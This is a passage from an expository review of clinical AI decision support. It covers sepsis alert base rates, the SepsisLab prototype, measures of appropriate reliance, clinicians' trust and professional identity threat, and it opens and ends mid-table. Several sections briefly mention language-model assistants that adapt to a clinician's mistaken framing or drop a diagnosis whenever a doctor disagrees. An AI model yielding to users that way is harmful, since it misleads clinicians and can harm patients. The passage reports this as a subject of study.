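| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 200 |
| True alerts (80% of these) | 16 | 160 |
| Patients without sepsis | 980 | 800 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 98 | 80 |
| All alerts | 114 | 240 |
| Alerts that are right | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% |

The same software's alerts are right about one time in seven on the general wards and two times in three in the high-risk unit. A nurse who moved from the unit to the wards would probably think the software was broken.

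This calculation is quicker with odds. An alert is 8 times as likely in a patient with sepsis (80%) as in a patient without it (10%), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8. On the general wards, the odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%. In the high-risk unit, they rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67%.

On the general wards, 4 of the 886 patients who trigger no alert have sepsis, or about 0.5%. In the high-risk unit, it is 40 of 760, or about 5%. Staff in the unit have good reason to believe an alert, but they should be much less reassured by its absence than staff on the general wards.

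This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on every ward, which often makes the alerts look more accurate than they are. If the effects of surgery lowered specificity to 70% on a surgical ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, there would be 294 false alerts for every 16 true ones, and only 5% of alerts would be right.

A percentage score needs different treatment from a plain alert because it already includes a base rate. Suppose 8% of the patients in the model's training records developed sepsis, but only 4% of patients on the surgical ward do. If the two groups differ in no other way, the odds behind the woman's 22% should shrink by the same proportion as the overall odds of sepsis, which brings her risk down to about 12%. But if the hospital has already recalibrated the model for this ward, the 22% needs no such correction, and a doctor who lowers it because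 "sepsis is rare here" would be counting the ward's lower rate twice. He can avoid this mistake only if someone has told him which patients the percentage describes.

### Attaching guidelines to a prediction

Software can supply some of the evidence. *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (2021) describes a system that predicts chronic kidney disease in patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers connected its output to 17 recommendations that software had extracted from two chapters of the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. They distinguished clinicians who want to understand their patients as a group from those choosing a treatment for one patient, because the two need different evidence.

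In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) used language models to find relevant guideline passages and linked them to the predicted risk and to the patient data that contributed most to it. A list of weights might show that a laboratory result raised a patient's risk, and the guideline text could add what doctors usually do about it. A panel of experts saw value in this, which is encouraging but doesn't show that anyone would make better decisions with it.

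A passage can also be accurate and relevant to the disease without settling the question. For example, software could display, beside the 22%, the sepsis guideline's advice to avoid unnecessary drugs against anaerobic bacteria. This would not help the doctor and the nurse, because they are trying to work out whether the woman needs such drugs.

### A sepsis system redesigned around the missing test

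Timing seems to be the biggest weakness of existing sepsis alerts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic, a widely used patient record system. An emergency physician said that doctors who relied on it would usually be "three to four hours behind". When a patient first arrives, much of the data the model needs doesn't exist yet or hasn't been entered.

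Two of the physicians described an alert that appeared shortly after they had diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to it. A nurse could record that treatment had begun or silence the alert for a short time, after which it would go off again.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the module helped with the wrong step, because it addressed only clinicians' final decision and not the earlier work of forming a hypothesis, gathering data and testing the hypothesis. They therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and suggests up to five tests that would reduce the uncertainty.

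To find those tests, the software fills in the missing results many times with plausible values and recalculates the risk each time. If the risk varies widely, the missing results matter, and the software estimates how much each test would narrow the range. A doctor can click on lactate and see the likely effect before taking any blood. For the woman on the ward, the software would have suggested a missing test that her doctor could order.

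The researchers tested the method on past hospital records by measuring how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The model did so 79% of the time with no laboratory results and 90% of the time with all of them. When the software chose which results to add, the model reached 89% with fewer than a tenth of them. A few well-chosen tests can therefore provide most of the information, at least in records where the results already exist.

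The evidence from clinicians is much weaker. The same six clinicians tried the prototype in sessions of about half an hour. All six liked the test suggestions and said they would use them. But the researchers had recruited them through personal contacts and built the system to address the complaints these clinicians had raised, so a favorable response was likely. The study did not measure whether their diagnoses improved.

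### Information with and without a recommendation

SepsisLab is based partly on the idea that clinicians need information more than a verdict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested this idea in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians who treat injured children. They listened to reports of 12 cases based on real patients and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds to answer.

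In three cases, participants had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as someone read them out, marking abnormal values and changes over time. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk level and a recommendation for each decision at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants did better with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had no clear effect (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the difference between these results does not establish that adding recommendations helped.

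The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Participants settled most of their answers before any recommendation appeared. Of these early answers, 64% were right in the cases that would later show a recommendation and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical until the recommendation appeared. The recommendation can hardly have caused most of that gap, which may be due to chance. After a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of 306 decisions.

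The researchers describe a dilemma about timing. Early advice can still change what a team does, but it is based on less information and is more likely to be wrong. Advice given after all the findings are in may reach people who have already decided. A ward has more time, since a doctor can reconsider antibiotics at ten o'clock, but the same dilemma applies to a 48-hour prediction. Parsons and colleagues describe one hospital that changed the timing of its sepsis alerts to match clinicians' own assessments, because clinicians tended to reject predictions they couldn't yet confirm at the bedside. That probably makes alerts easier to accept but gives up some of the warning time.

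### A copilot in nephrology and obstetrics

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a system designed to provide several kinds of context together. It predicts death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots the patient's risk across all visits, lists the factors that contributed most, and adds a summary written by a language model. A separate view compares the patient's results with those of other patients.

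Thirteen participants from kidney departments and three obstetricians each judged ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same data. With AICare, their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 and their perceived workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100. Both changes were statistically significant.

The effect on accuracy is less clear because the researchers could compare it for only eight participants. They were right in 62.5% of cases without AICare and 72.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The five senior clinicians improved and the three junior ones got worse, but these groups are too small to draw a conclusion about experience. The study shows that context can make clinicians surer of their judgement, but it doesn't provide clear evidence that their judgement improves.

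Participants rated the graph of risk over time as the most useful feature (83 out of 100) and the comparison with other patients as the least useful (77). The gap is small, but some comments were consistent with it. One obstetrician saw "research value" in the comparison, and another expected engineers to use it more than doctors at the point of care. Some kidney doctors liked it, though, because it helped them see which values were safe. The comparison used a sample of 100 other patients and did not show how often the predictions had been right in that hospital, so doctors might still welcome simpler information about the local population.

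A feature that works in one specialty needs adapting for the next. Kidney doctors follow a patient by calendar date, but obstetricians needed the graph to run by week of pregnancy. One obstetrician wanted the risk at 28 or 34 weeks instead of the language model's general advice, which a senior kidney doctor called "boilerplate". A resident pointed out that the system had no access to subtle changes in a patient's mental state or to swelling that a doctor can see at the bedside.

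### Telling a chatbot about the patient

A conversational assistant seems to remove this last limitation because clinicians can type anything they have noticed. The nurse, for example, can mention the walk to the bathroom.

Clinicians provide context when it is easy. In the study by Rahdari and colleagues, they gave the assistant a rich description of the case in 82% of encounters. But the researchers had prepared written cases, so someone had already selected the relevant facts. On a ward, clinicians have to select the facts themselves, and they will tend to include those that fit their current idea of the problem.

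Suppose the junior doctor types that his patient has "the fast heart rate you'd expect after surgery" and asks whether she needs any more pain relief. He has left out the white cell count and the alert, and described a possible sign of sepsis as normal. The assistant could give sound, accurate advice about pain relief while the patient develops an infection.

Something similar happened in the study, though without any known harm. One participant settled on a complete antibiotic plan and then asked only how to adjust the dose of vancomycin for a patient with poor kidney function. The reply also discussed alternative treatments, but the participant stopped reading at the dose. The participant had not asked whether vancomycin was the right drug, and a correct dose is little use if the patient needs a different one.

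The assistant may also adapt to a mistaken framing. In the experiment with published case records, clinicians' input steered an AI toward harmful recommendations. Rahdari and colleagues cite Hager and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were sensitive to the wording of a question and to the amount and order of the information. Two doctors could therefore give the same facts about the same patient and get different advice, with each finding some support for their initial view.

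In the second part of their study, Rahdari and colleagues had five clinicians write a referral note to a specialist, with a case summary and a question, and then used the note to prompt an AI assistant. Doctors already know how to write such notes, which have to include the facts a specialist needs to help. These clinicians read the replies more critically and checked whether the assistant had identified the main problem. One objected that it should have recommended oxygen first. This is only a promising idea, because there were so few participants and the study didn't measure whether their decisions improved.

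A referral note still contains only what its writer thinks is relevant. Developers could borrow from SepsisLab and have an assistant ask for the missing fact most likely to change its answer. For the woman on the ward, one question about her blood results might undo the doctor's framing.

### When context argues against a correct alert

Context could justify ignoring the alert even if it is right and the woman has an early leak that will cause sepsis by tomorrow night. If the surgeon had suspected a leak at four o'clock, started antibiotics and arranged a scan, an alert at six would add nothing. The emergency physicians described this situation to Zhang and colleagues. A hospital that counted each such dismissal as a missed case of sepsis would be blaming staff for missing cases they had already begun to treat.

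The patient's wishes can have the same effect. A surgeon in the trauma experiment objected that many emergency decisions rest on "values and not data". If a patient dying of cancer has decided against further treatment for infections, an accurate sepsis alert may prompt the team to check that she is comfortable, but it is not a reason to give her antibiotics.

In both cases, the team could accept that the alert is correct and still have a good reason not to follow it. "She looks well" is a different kind of reason because it disputes the risk. A nurse who worked with Sepsis Watch, another early-warning system, told researchers that doctors often declined to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the tool was meant to catch patients before they became unstable. A patient's appearance now is real but limited evidence about the next 48 hours.

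Invented numbers illustrate why looking well is only limited evidence against sepsis. Suppose 90% of patients without a leak look well on the second day, and so do 60% of patients with an early leak. Looking well then multiplies the odds of sepsis by 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67, and lowers the woman's risk from 22% to 16%. If the doctor also corrects for the lower rate of sepsis on surgical wards, and the two adjustments are independent, the woman's risk falls to about 8%.

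Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they have led the doctor to largely discount a correct alert. He has not necessarily made a mistake, because some patients with an 8% risk do have sepsis. He can justify withholding antibiotics at that risk, but he can't justify doing nothing when a lactate test is cheap and he can examine her again at ten. He should also be wary of the adjustments because they are convenient for him. Nobody on the ward has measured how many patients with an early leak look well, and a doctor who already doubts the alert will probably guess a low number.

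A fact that applies to every patient on the ward, such as "surgical patients always have a fast heart rate", is not enough to dismiss this alert, because doctors could use it to dismiss nearly every alert, including all the true ones. The hospital should check that fact against the ward's own records and then use it to recalibrate the model or change the threshold. The doctor at the bedside needs a reason specific to this woman, and he needs to keep checking that it still holds. For example, her walk to the bathroom that afternoon stops being a reason to wait if her heart rate is 118 at ten o'clock and she no longer wants to get out of bed.

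## Trust, and when it is warranted

When the junior doctor goes back to the patient at ten o'clock, his trust in the alert will partly determine how hard he looks for signs of a leak. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's errors, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, so the doctor relies on the alert if he acts on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, draws the same distinction.

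A doctor could trust an alert system in general but not rely on it for a patient he has examined, or distrust it and still prescribe antibiotics when it alerts him because he is short of time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI followed its advice more, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust will therefore learn fairly little about how they respond to alerts.

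A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust for a particular job. The same sepsis alert can deserve much more trust in a high-risk unit, where two alerts in three are right, than on general wards, where one in seven is. The job also matters. One senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) trusted a predictive tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

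Trust in a system is warranted when it matches how trustworthy the system is and is based on evidence of that trustworthiness. A nurse who trusts an accurate alert because the screen looks professional is right only by luck, since she would also trust an inaccurate alert on the same screen.

### Why more trust is not always better

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of the early research on AI advice aimed to increase trust or acceptance. That aim would be sensible if the advice were always right, but when it is sometimes wrong, the best policy depends on the kind of errors the system makes.

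If a system's errors are random, a clinician can't tell which advice is wrong, so she should rely on whichever is more accurate, the system or her own judgment. But if the errors have a pattern, she may be able to learn it. For example, a nurse might notice that a sepsis model gives patients high scores for the first three days after any operation. She could then follow its advice for some patients and reject it for others, and do better than either she or the model would alone. Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance. More trust makes this harder if it leads her to stop looking for the pattern.

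### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The obvious way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. However, this gives a doctor credit for following the software when he had already reached the same diagnosis by himself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed, and calculate two percentages:

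- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switched to right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which a person who was right resisted wrong advice.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Someone who followed the AI only when it was right would score 100% on both.

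Suppose clinicians disagree with an AI about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. The AI is right in 60 cases and the clinicians in 40. The table compares outcomes under two invented systems, A and B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians were wrong and switched to right advice (of 60) | 42 (RAIR 70%) | 54 (RAIR 90%) |
| Clinicians were right and held firm (of 40) | 20 (RSR 50%) | 8 (RSR 20%) |
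| Correct final decisions | 62 | 62 |
| Times clinicians followed wrong advice | 20 | 32 |
| Times clinicians followed any advice | 62 | 86 |

Both systems lead to 62 correct decisions, compared with 60 if clinicians always followed the AI. A hospital that measured only accuracy would see no difference between them, and one that measured uptake would prefer B. But clinicians using B follow the AI in 80% of the cases where it is wrong, compared with 50% for A.

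B is not clearly worse for these 100 patients. Its users give up 12 more right answers than A's users, but they also stick to 12 fewer wrong ones, and a missed leak harms a patient just as much when the mistake is the doctor's own. The difference between the systems matters more if the AI's accuracy changes. Suppose the hospital extends both systems to surgical patients, for whom the AI is right in only 30 of 100 disagreements. Nobody tells the clinicians that it is less accurate for these patients, so they keep switching and holding firm at the same rates. A then leads to 56 correct decisions and B to 41. If an update instead makes the AI right in 80 of 100 disagreements, B leads to 76 and A to 66. High trust helps while a system is good and improving, but it puts patients at risk if the system gets worse and nobody notices.

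Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Both A and B would pass this test, but the test seems too lenient for a system whose users accept four-fifths of its wrong advice. Reporting the two percentages is more informative.

Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-only explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease), so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

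A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another, but did not measurably help people reject wrong advice.

### The measures in practice

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and half also saw which words had influenced it. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

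Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Stated trust hardly differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Explanations therefore seem to have changed people's behaviour without changing their stated trust, and the questionnaire alone would not have shown this effect.

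Dermatologists relied on AI much less than these online participants did. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists, mostly recruited through a German professional association, to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%).

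The dermatologists gained 139 right answers and lost 82, an improvement of about one percentage point over more than 5,000 decisions. Relying on the AI more would probably have helped them, if they had kept most of their resistance to wrong advice. Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less. Those who tended to trust technology in general relied on it slightly more, partly because they trusted this system more. A dermatologist's general trust in technology is not evidence that the software is accurate.

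Jackson and colleagues similarly found across 45 studies that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI predicted how often they accepted its recommendations. Some of the trust that researchers measure must therefore have formed before clinicians had any evidence about the specific system.

The two measures require clinicians to give an answer before they see the advice, but on a ward the score is often on the screen before anyone has formed a view. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may become anchored to their first answer, which could make the dermatologists look more stubborn than they would be in a clinic. The measures also require knowing who was right, which is hard to establish for a patient who received antibiotics and stayed well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

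### What health workers say they need

Most research on clinicians' trust is about what would increase it. Tun and colleagues reviewed 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024, of which 12 came from the United States and 17 took place only in hospitals. The samples ranged from small focus groups to more than 1,000 people. The reviewers sorted the findings into eight themes: transparency, training and familiarity, usability, clinical reliability, credibility and validation, ethics (including legal liability), human-centred design, and customisation and control.

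Of these themes, reliability and validation give clinicians a reason to trust the system, because they concern whether the advice is right. Transparency and training may help clinicians judge that for themselves. Usability gives no such reason, since making a sepsis alert easier to read doesn't make it more accurate. A vendor could therefore follow several of the review's recommendations and end up with a well-liked product that clinicians have no more reason to trust than before.

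Readers can't tell from the review which themes matter most. Sixteen of the studies were purely qualitative and four were surveys, so the evidence is mainly what health workers told researchers. The reviewers also included studies of acceptance and reliance alongside studies of trust, and the study designs varied too much for them to combine the results.

Other studies suggest that clinicians care more about evidence of performance than about explanations. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, but still wanted explanations. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 24.6% of respondents were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer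 and 39.4% were not. About nine in ten said knowing the tool's accuracy was essential or highly important to trusting it, and nearly as many said the same of its limitations.

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants were prepared to trust AI that was transparent, locally validated and endorsed by their institution, provided it was clear who was accountable. They wanted it to support their judgement, particularly in screening and flagging risks, and worried about errors presented with confidence. Medication was a recurring concern, including interactions between drugs and herbal products.

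Local validation is a particularly good condition for trust, because a model developed elsewhere may not suit Jordanian patients or prescribing habits. Institutional endorsement is weaker evidence. It should reassure a nurse only if the hospital has tested the alert on its own patients, rather than just signed a contract. Clear accountability gives somebody a reason to check the advice, though it doesn't make the advice more accurate.

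The interviews can't show whether participants would apply these conditions on a busy shift. Participants needed only some awareness of digital health tools or decision support, so some were discussing systems they expected to use in the future. The researchers chose the 22 participants for variety in profession and seniority, so the interviews can't show how common any view is in Jordan.

### Lower trust without rejection

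Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust and behaviour in the same people. The participants in this pilot study were 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, 10 of them right and 11 deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants learned whether each recommendation was right only after rating it.

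Trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other factors. Participants therefore had some sense of which advice was wrong, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5%), including some cases where they ran out of time.

Participants made the correct choice in 66% of cases, whereas accepting all the AI's advice would have been correct in only 48%, so these results are less discouraging than they sound. The study's main lesson is that lower trust scores for bad advice do not necessarily mean that staff are rejecting it, as a hospital might wrongly assume.

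The study has several limitations. Nobody checked the participants' credentials, and the AI was wrong more than half the time, which is true of few products in use. Participants saw the advice together with the case, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. The trust score also included how likely participants were to act on the advice, which is close to a measure of reliance. They answered that question just after choosing whether to accept the advice. Despite this overlap, the trust score and the choices gave different impressions.

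### How trust changes with use

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human. On a ward, clinicians might therefore lose more trust in a sepsis alert after one conspicuous false alarm than they would in a colleague who made the same mistake.

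The nurse-dominant pilot offers only partial support for this. Both groups saw four right recommendations and then a wrong one. In one group, the average trust score fell from 5.38 to 3.56 at that point. But participants gave this rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so they were reacting to advice that looked doubtful. Over all 21 cases, trust declined in one group and stayed about level in the other. The groups saw different cases and only one had a time limit, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

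Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next. Participants may have carried over their impression of the AI, or some people may tend to give higher ratings than others.

Explanations may matter more at the start of this process than later. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, and showed each two scenarios from a tool that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The prediction was right in both scenarios, but two explanation methods gave different accounts of it. In one scenario, only one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list.

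The disagreement bothered participants less than one might expect. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and one nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation, "I would probably always take that seriously". Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust and matter less as users experience how well the tool performs, particularly if they are already experts.

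This is plausible, since a doctor who has seen an alert be right on 50 patients has better evidence than a list of weights. But it is an inference from single interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. No participant had used AI-based decision support before, and the researchers did not follow anyone as they got used to the tool. Because both predictions were right, the study also can't show how clinicians would react to a poor explanation of a wrong prediction.

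Agreement and familiarity can also mislead clinicians. Twelve of the 14 participants said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. Agreement is some evidence of accuracy if clinicians are usually right, but they cannot learn from it how the tool performs when they are wrong, which is when they need it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. A doctor on a ward may also never find out whether an alert was right, because the patient moves to another unit or recovers on antibiotics that may not have been needed. After months of use, the doctor would then be familiar with the alert but have little evidence of its accuracy.

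### Whether the power to contest raises trust

Many clinicians say they want control over AI. Control is one of Tun and colleagues' eight themes, and the cancer imaging experts described earlier linked their trust to experiences of challenging AI results. Both findings describe what clinicians think. The best-known experiment on the question comes from outside medicine.

In three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) offered people money for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. People were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes. People seemed to want some control over the outcome, but more control made little further difference.

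Choosing to use an algorithm is reliance, so the result isn't direct evidence about trust. It also isn't evidence about contestability in the full sense, because participants changed a number and nobody considered their reasons. On the ward, this would be like letting the junior doctor move the 22% up or down by a few points. With an alert threshold of 20%, lowering it by that much would be enough to prevent the alert.

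There seems to be no equivalent experiment that randomly gave or denied clinicians the power to contest medical advice. Küper and colleagues expected dermatologists who felt in command of technology to trust their system more, but that feeling is a personal trait, so it can't show what happens when a hospital gives staff more control. Schaffernak and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with written scenarios that AI support was more acceptable when the physician visibly kept the power to decide. Those experiments were about patients' trust, which may depend on different things than clinicians' trust does.

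The power to contest could raise a clinician's trust by three routes, and they differ in whether the extra trust would be warranted.

The first is feeling in control. A doctor who can adjust a score may worry less about being stuck with a bad one, and so use the system more. This is the most likely explanation of the forecasting results, since even tiny adjustments were enough to increase use. Greater use benefits patients if the system is better than the doctor, as the algorithm was better than the participants in those studies. But the feeling of control would be just as strong with a bad system, and a hospital could produce it even with a "disagree" button that has no effect.

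Catching errors is a second way that contesting advice could raise or lower trust. If the doctor discovers a mistyped heart rate behind an alert, he will rightly distrust that score. He may also become more willing to use the system, because he now knows he can spot such mistakes, or he may lose confidence in it altogether, as people did after seeing an algorithm err. The extra confidence would be warranted only for the kind of error he can catch. The experiments on explanations showed that clinicians are much worse at spotting advice that is wrong but medically plausible, so success with typing errors could make him overconfident.

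The third route is getting an answer to an objection. Suppose the doctor reports that the model seems to score surgical patients too high. A month later, the hospital replies that he was right and that it has recalibrated the model. The system is now more trustworthy, and he has evidence of it. A reply that he was wrong could also justify more trust, if it showed him that patients with these scores developed sepsis as often as the model predicted. From either reply, he learns something about the system's accuracy and about whether the hospital deals with problems.

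This route seems the most likely to produce warranted trust, but there is little direct evidence for it. The participants in Jordan wanted clear accountability, and Abu Assab and colleagues suggest that institutions set out how staff can challenge or override AI outputs. Neither is evidence that answering objections changes trust. An answer can also be empty, as when a chatbot drops its diagnosis whenever a doctor disagrees.

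A trial could separate the three routes by giving four groups of clinicians the same advice, some of it wrong. The first group would have no control, the second could adjust the scores slightly, the third could inspect and correct the inputs, and the fourth could send objections to a colleague who would investigate and reply. The trial would need to measure RAIR and RSR as well as trust. Trust might rise as much in the second group as in the fourth, even if only the fourth became better at telling right advice from wrong. A hospital that looked only at the trust questionnaire would then probably choose score adjustment because it is cheaper.

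## Professional identity, and what threatens it

A doctor can trust a sepsis alert and still dislike how it changes his job. If the alert spots sepsis earlier than a junior doctor does, he has good reason to rely on it. But he has spent years learning to recognise a sick patient, and that skill now seems less needed on the ward.

Professional identity is how people define themselves as members of their profession, including its expertise, autonomy and standing. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as the answer to the question "Who am I as a professional?" Doctors begin to form theirs as students, refine it in practice and do not change it easily. Jussupow and colleagues take an identity threat to be an experience that a person interprets as a sign of "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment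 of an identity". An AI alert could harm the value of being a doctor if patients came to think less of doctors' skill. It could harm the meaning if the job became supervising software, and the enactment if hospital protocol left the doctor no decision to make.

Software can also strengthen a professional identity. For example, a nurse who has trouble getting a doctor to come may be able to use an alert to support her request. *Exploring the role of professional identity* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 131 studies of CDSSs and found that the systems can both threaten and enhance professional identity in the same areas: control and autonomy, skills and expertise, and relationships with patients. Clinicians' perceptions depended partly on their status and expertise, and tended to improve as implementation went on.

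### Job loss, distrust and reduced autonomy

Identity threat differs from fear of losing one's job, though the two are easy to confuse. Losing the job is an economic harm, whereas being left with only an assistant's work would harm a doctor's identity even if the salary stayed the same. One participant in the survey by Jussupow and colleagues mixed the two worries, predicting that computers would replace physicians, who would then do only an assistant's work.

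Distrust is a belief that the system will make mistakes, and it can fall as the threat to professional identity rises. A very accurate alert gives a junior doctor more reason to trust it, but also more reason to wonder why he is needed on the ward. He would distrust an alert that was usually wrong, but it would hardly make him doubt his own value.

Reduced autonomy limits what doctors may decide, and whether that threatens their identity depends on how they see the change. A protocol that fixes the dose of an antibiotic removes a decision, but few doctors base their sense of themselves on calculating doses. Doctors can also feel threatened when they keep every decision, for instance if a patient listens to their opinion and then asks what the computer thinks.

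### How researchers measure the threat

Several studies of AI and identity borrow from a scale by Walter and Lopez (2008), in *Physician acceptance of information technologies*. As their subtitle says, they were interested in perceived threat to professional autonomy. A Taiwanese study of mobile patient records, *Exploring critical factors influencing physicians’ acceptance of mobile electronic medical records*, lists six statements adapted from their work. Physicians rate how far they agree that the technology may reduce:

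- their control over clinical decisions
- their discretion over patient care
- their control over each step of that care
- their control over scarce resources.

Another statement is about monitoring by people who do not provide care, and the last is about whether the technology would benefit the profession. A high score therefore shows that a doctor expects to lose control. That may well threaten the doctor's professional identity, but the scale cannot show whether it does.

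Other researchers start from identity process theory, developed by the psychologist Glynis Breakwell. In this theory, people try to preserve their distinctiveness (what sets them apart), continuity (being the same person over time), self-esteem and self-efficacy (a sense that they can do what matters to them). Anything that undermines one of these is a threat. Jussupow and colleagues used a four-item scale of this kind, with statements about Sherlock, the AI system in their survey, such as "Using Sherlock makes me feel less competent". This scale is closer to identity in the ordinary sense, but it also includes feeling "less unique as a person", which a doctor could easily deny even if a ward tool had changed his job considerably.

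### The Kiel experiment

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run from Kiel University in Germany with a fictitious system very like the one in the invented case. Between late 2022 and summer 2023, 292 people viewed a ward screen that flagged a patient as at high risk of sepsis within 48 hours. They were 278 medical students, eight physicians and six nursing professionals. The students were in their seventh semester on average, and most had several years of bedside experience.

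The researchers created eight versions of the system by including or omitting each of three features. They randomly assigned each participant to one version, with 24 to 45 participants per version.

- **Explanation:** the screen listed the patient data behind the risk score, such as vital signs, laboratory values and recent procedures.
- **Detailed advice:** the system specified preventive steps, such as changing a catheter and taking samples for microbiology, and linked to the German sepsis guideline. Without this feature, it made only a general call for prevention.
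- **Signature:** the participant had to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned actions.

Participants then rated their trust in the system and the threat to their professional identity, both on five-point scales. The threat scale came from Walter and Lopez, and the researchers kept four of its six items after a statistical check. If the items were in the same order as in the Taiwanese study, the four they kept are all about control, so "identity threat" in this experiment probably means expected loss of control.

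The average threat score was only 1.9 out of 5, so most participants did not feel very threatened by any version. The table gives the main coefficients, which seem to be in points on the five-point scales.

| Effect | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation on trust | 0.508 | 0.258 to 0.758 |
| Detailed advice on trust | 0.262 | 0.067 to 0.456 |
| Signature on trust | 0.024 | −0.173 to 0.222 |
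| Explanation on threat, apart from trust | 0.351 | 0.052 to 0.651 |
| Detailed advice on threat, apart from trust | −0.072 | −0.301 to 0.158 |
| Signature on threat, apart from trust | 0.339 | 0.110 to 0.569 |
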